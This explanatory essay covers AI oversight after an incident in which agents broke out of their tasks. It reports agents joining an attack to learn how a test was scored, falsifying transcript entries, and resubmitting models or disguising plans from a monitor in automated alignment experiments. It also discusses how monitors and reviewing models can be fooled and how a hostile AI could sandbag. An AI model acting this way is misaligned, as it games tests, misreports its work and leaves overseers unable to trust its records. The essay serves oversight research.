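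Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, which makes it an integrity violation more than a failure of ability. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

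OpenAI slowed down in response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian article relaying the Guardian, reports that OpenAI later postponed its next model because of its researchers' safety concerns and paused training of its most advanced ones. News agencies disagree about the reason for that second pause. The Press Trust of India pointed to a new incident on 20 September, and the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer.

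These pauses are refusals by the overseer. They were broad because OpenAI had to act before it fully understood what had happened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve this. If an overseer can't tell which agents would break out, the only way to protect outsiders is to stop all of them.

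### When the suspect supplies the evidence

An overseer who wants to replace a general pause with a narrower measure must find out which agents did what, and why. She depends largely on records of what the agents said and did. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the reviewers found were small tests and easy to spot, but the reviewers could not rule out that other agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

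The volume of material was a second problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one reader around 65 years of full-time work.

The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its accounts did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

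This resembles the case of the repair robot, whose perfect record gave no information about sabotage. A reassuring summary is good evidence only if a model that was protecting the agents would have been unlikely to write it. These summaries included much that was damaging to the agents, which a model fully committed to protecting them would presumably have left out. But a model could report the obvious misconduct and omit the worst, so the review is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they did not do.

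Reading a random sample by hand is a partial remedy. If 7 per cent of transcripts contain falsified entries, a sample of 30 has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one. If something happened in only one of 1,300 transcripts, the sample has about a 2 per cent chance of including it. Reading even 30 transcripts of two million tokens each would take 3,000 hours, so the reviewers checked selected passages instead.

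Overseers can also give less weight to what an agent writes about itself. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or justifications, so that these can't lead to a bad decision. When the company tested a version that also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions, that version did worse.

However, an overseer who ignores an agent's reasoning gives up useful evidence. Actions that look harmless one at a time may belong to a harmful plan, and at OpenAI the written reasoning revealed why agents had joined the attack. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary. Monitoring reasoning works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model will actually do and is clear enough to follow.

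Another remedy is to give outsiders more access. The reviewers could not run the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants for such investigations, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. If investigators could put the same model in similar situations, they would learn how it behaves without relying on its records.

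Reviewers' independence from the company matters, as does their independence from the model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the reviewers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. It gave them free use of its models but did not otherwise pay them. They acknowledge that they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The commenter on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give reviewers the kind of access and editorial freedom that US air-accident investigators have.

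### Did the public lose trust?

Surveys taken after the break-in found widespread distrust of AI companies, but so did surveys from before it.

| Date in 2026 | Finding among US adults |
|---|---|
| February | 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly |
| May | 69% distrusted the companies that develop AI |
| July | *The Hugging Face break-in* |
| September | 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
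| November | 33% had confidence in tech leaders |

The February figure comes from a Pew survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and the May figure from Văn hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động*, a Vietnamese article on American polls. The September figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, reported in 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The most recent figure is from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026), which found less confidence in tech leaders than in the other groups in the survey.

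The attack's effect on trust in AI companies is unknown, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about it shortly before and shortly after. The first three figures rise, and 최 links the public's unease to the break-in and other security incidents, but two thirds of the rise came before July. The questions also differed. Someone may distrust a company's leaders more than its products, and "tech leaders" in the November survey includes leaders outside AI.

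Every year, Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned jumped from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. It was 52 per cent in June 2026, a month before the break-in, according to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nearly two thirds told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64 per cent of respondents to another poll thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

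In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger the article mentions. People may have become more worried about hacking in particular, but there is no earlier result to compare this with.

Some people use AI even though they distrust the companies that make it. In the February survey, 49 per cent of adults used AI chatbots and 59 per cent distrusted the companies, so at least 8 per cent did both. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that 34 per cent of people in Britain who used AI every day had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 76 per cent of those who never used it. This may be because, as with robots, people who already like AI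 use it more.

Many people choose options short of rejecting AI when pollsters offer them. Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that, in the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of Americans wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until people could assess its safety, and 47 per cent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Only 19 per cent wanted the current pace or a faster one.

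### When does distrust improve supervision?

Distrust helps most when the overseer knows where the machine is likely to fail. The students whose alarm missed failures used that knowledge well. The students who got false alarms had equally specific information but came to doubt the whole device, perhaps because false alarms are so noticeable and annoying. So accurate information about a machine's weaknesses is not always enough, and a designer may have to remove some of the false alarms before overseers can use that information.

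The overseer also needs enough time for each decision. Suppose she has five hours a day to review an agent that takes 1,000 actions, one of which is dangerous. She could look at everything, or she could look only at what Anthropic's classifier would flag, assuming it made errors at the rates in the company's tests:

| What she reviews | Items a day | Time for each | Chance that an item is dangerous | Dangerous actions she never sees |
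|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 18 seconds | 0.1% | None |
| Actions flagged by the fast filter | 86 | 3.5 minutes | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Actions flagged by both stages | 5 | 1 hour | 17% | 17% |

A very distrustful employer might insist on the first row, because a person then sees every dangerous action. But 18 seconds is too little time for the reviewer to understand an action properly, and after several hundred harmless ones she will probably approve the rest out of habit. If she would catch half the dangerous actions with 18 seconds for each and nearly all of them with an hour for each, she would stop about 50 per cent by reviewing everything and about 83 per cent by reviewing five items. Using the fast filter alone would stop even more if she could catch more than about nine in ten of the dangerous actions with three and a half minutes for each.

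The last two rows assume that the classifier's mistakes are unintentional. If the overseer suspects that the classifier would let certain actions through on purpose, the 17 per cent is no longer much use to her. She could then spend part of her day reading a random sample of the actions it allowed, so that it could not predict which ones she would read.

Supervisors who distrust an AI system tend to refuse it entirely when they have no practical way to tell good output from bad. This can be the right decision. The volunteer projects that banned AI-written code did not have enough people to check it, and OpenAI could not immediately tell which of its agents were safe to run. But refusing everything teaches supervisors nothing new about the system, so the refusal tends to last until somebody investigates or gives in. OpenAI was able to pause while it looked for the cause. A hospital that depends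 on an AI system to read its scans may have to switch the same system back on the next morning, even though the staff now trust it less.

An overseer who distrusts an AI system can still approve its actions routinely. If refusing means a delay, an argument with a manager or an evening of extra work, she may click "approve" as often as a trusting overseer and feel worse about it. Whoever appointed her would then be wrong to feel reassured by her low score on a trust questionnaire. The maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code was in a better position, because he could point to a particular fault and had the authority to refuse, and his project lost nothing by doing without the change.

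## Should a distrusted AI be used to repair AI systems?

AI developers now face a choice much like the wheelchair owner's. They use AI systems to find and correct faults in other AI systems, although they do not fully trust the systems doing the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the leading models already help develop their successors. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several safety failures in language models with very little human help.

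Repairing AI systems is part of alignment research, which tries to make them behave as people intend. If the AI doing the repair is unreliable or hostile, its fixes may fail or do harm, but a developer who refuses its help still has a faulty model.

### How the automated researchers worked

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small, openly available language models. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief, leaking personal information and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, so they were testing their own company's product.

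For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Those five repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a way to retrain the faulty model.
2. It writes a short paper about the method before it sees any results, so it can't change its account afterwards.
3. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, reads the code and blocks any method that breaks the rules, for example by training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
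4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where the other agents can see it.

The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

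gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resisted 60 per cent of jailbreaks before training and 90 per cent afterwards, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The program then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures together and takes a root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average is 60 per cent. Agents therefore could not score well by succeeding on one kind of test and neglecting the rest. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

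### Did the fixes work?

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the researchers had withheld from the agents. The researchers then tested one leading method for each fault with Petri, an auditing tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

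When agents trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training that a commercial model would normally go through.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. But fallible humans choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as a good answer. The paper is worded more carefully and contrasts open-ended human judgement with tests that researchers specified in advance.

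Some of the agents cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, although the agents' instructions contained no examples from the benchmarks. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. (Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.)

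The true rate may be higher than 2.4 per cent, because Claude Opus 4.8 also decided which suspicious cases were cheating, and it may have the same blind spots as the agents it was checking. The agents also weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure is weak evidence about a system that was trying hard to avoid it.

### Why the comparison with people is limited

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, for lying under pressure, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

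However, the people never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods for each fault. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage to the model's other abilities. A researcher might have corrected this after one trial run.

Choosing the best of many results also inflates the agents' score. If all the methods were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each fault, would score only one above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

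An AI agent costs about $4 an hour in fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors. One human researcher cost $1,200 for the full eight hours. A developer could therefore afford to run many more trials with agents, even if people with the same feedback would produce better ideas.

### Research that has no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 in AI fees and extra computing power to answer it. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

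| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Correct a fault that benchmarks measure | Answer an open research question |
| Judge | Benchmarks and an auditing tool | Researchers who had studied the same question |
| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Both papers rejected (2 and 1 out of 6) |

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They gave up promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and spent less than half of their budget for AI fees. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

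The agent looking for a detector tried a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". If a developer accepted a conclusion like that about a safety problem, she might stop looking for a warning sign that exists. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better, so the failures seem to have come from a lack of competence.

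Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. The study discloses that several of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

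The two experiments also set different standards, since a fix only had to improve a faulty model, while a paper had to be good enough for a leading conference. Comparing the experiments therefore can't show how much of the agents' success with the ten faults came from having a score to aim at.

### The case for accepting the work

A person can often test a fix that she couldn't have written. Someone who knows nothing about training language models can still count how often a model lies before and after the fix. She doesn't have to trust or like the AI that produced the fix, as long as it had no influence over the test. Counting failures also leaves less room for the prejudice that led some programmers to criticise code they thought a machine had written.

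Refusal also leaves known faults in place. Suppose a model lies in 40 of every 100 conversations in which a user pressures it. An automated fix that cut this by 85 per cent would bring it down to six, while a human fix that cut it by 20 per cent would bring it down to 32. A developer who chose the human fix would accept lies in 26 more of every 100 such conversations. The difference would be smaller if people had time to improve their ideas, so the harm from refusal depends partly on how long the developer can wait.

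In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that making very powerful AI safe may take a huge amount of work, and that AI may soon speed up the development of more capable systems. If safety research depended on a small number of slow humans, it would fall behind. He considers slowing AI development extremely important, but doesn't think the world can count on a long pause. Carlsmith was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and has since moved to Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in whether AI is used for safety research.

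Carlsmith also argues that developers could begin by automating research that experiments can check, and use it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, they could give people arguments with deliberate mistakes and measure which kinds of AI assistance help them find the mistakes.

### The case for refusing it

Tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no target when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. A hostile AI would have a reason to correct every tested fault and leave the others alone. People could not then judge its intentions from its test results, just as 20 good repairs could not rule out that a robot was waiting to sabotage a more important job.

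Refusing the AI's help does not remove any unlisted faults the model already had. Those faults become more dangerous only if the developer takes the successful fix as a sign that the whole model is safe and gives it more important work. Faults that the AI adds are a stronger reason to refuse, because the model would not otherwise have them. Rules like those in the experiment make it harder to add faults, since the agents could not train a model on their own answers. Most of their methods used the faulty model's own output instead. But the agents still wrote the training code, and the monitor that approved it was the same model as the agents.

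Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-written safety research could be convincing and badly wrong even if no AI intended harm. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be those that human reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI might store a test for hidden plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train and check AI systems that do research, rather than an end to their use.

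*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* rejects the approach more firmly. It argues that people who aren't experts in alignment can't reliably train an AI to do expert work, because they can't distinguish expert work from work that only looks expert. The essay compares them to the managers of American car companies, who it says make ugly cars because they have bad taste, and can't solve the problem by hiring because they can't recognise a good designer.

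This objection is weaker for the ten measured faults, because the people who built the benchmarks had already decided what a good result would look like and the buyer didn't need the designer's taste. It is much stronger for the open research questions, which had no benchmark. The graders in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did recognise poor work, but they had spent months on the same questions, and few developers could find such a reviewer for every piece of AI research.

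Another worry is that the same automation will speed up dangerous research more than safety research. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, argues that this could end in an irreversible failure, partly because oversight breaks down as the amount of AI work grows. This is a stronger reason to restrain the development of more capable systems than to refuse a particular safety fix, because refusing the fix would not slow the other research.

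### Which fixes can people check?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. Some work improves a number. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can repeat an experiment or check a proof. For the rest, such as an overall strategy or an argument about risks that nobody can yet test, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Applied to AI repairs, this gives roughly the following division:

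| Work by the AI | What people can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fix for a known fault | Results on tests the AI has not seen | Faults outside the tests |
| Training data | The examples themselves, and a model trained on them | Wider effects of the examples |
| A tool that detects faults | Whether it finds faults that people planted | Faults unlike the planted ones |
| An experimental finding | Whether the experiment gives the same result again | A wrong interpretation |
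| A verdict that a new model is safe | Individual pieces of evidence | Errors that the pieces share |

Training data are a useful intermediate case. In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet 5 had tuned its solution to that audit, so the result is weak evidence about other faults. The solution used only about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in 40 hours at a minute each. Reading the 300,000 examples in one published training method would take 5,000 hours.

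People could read every training example and still not know what a model will learn from them. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by Betley and others in which training language models on insecure code made them notably misaligned, a much wider change than the examples would suggest. A reviewer who checked only whether the examples looked relevant to the task could miss such an effect, so people also need to test the trained model on things unrelated to the fix.

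The overall judgement of whether a model is safe is the hardest to check, because it depends on how the pieces of evidence relate to each other. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden fault. Ten AI-written studies then find no fault, and each is twice as likely to find none in a safe model as in a faulty one. If the studies are independent, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.02 per cent. If they all depend on one shared assumption and so succeed or fail together, they count as only one study, and the chance falls to 11 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written studies to share more errors than human ones, because copies of one model had the same training.

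An AI's repair work needs stricter checking if the AI may be hostile. Carlsmith compares the problem to code review, which may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee has hidden on purpose. A hostile AI might also do worse work than it could, and a test that shows its fix is good can't show whether it withheld a better one. Carlsmith says that getting safety research from an AI that is plotting against its developers "should scare us", and that developers in that position should look for another plan first. If they went ahead, he would want the arrangement to be temporary, and he is more hopeful about work that experiments or proofs can check.

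The case for accepting a distrusted AI's help is strongest when it fixes a fault that people can already measure, and people or programs it can't influence test the fix. The case is weakest for accepting the AI's own opinion that a model is safe. A developer can therefore install a fix that makes a model lie less and still refuse to give that model any job she wouldn't have given it before.
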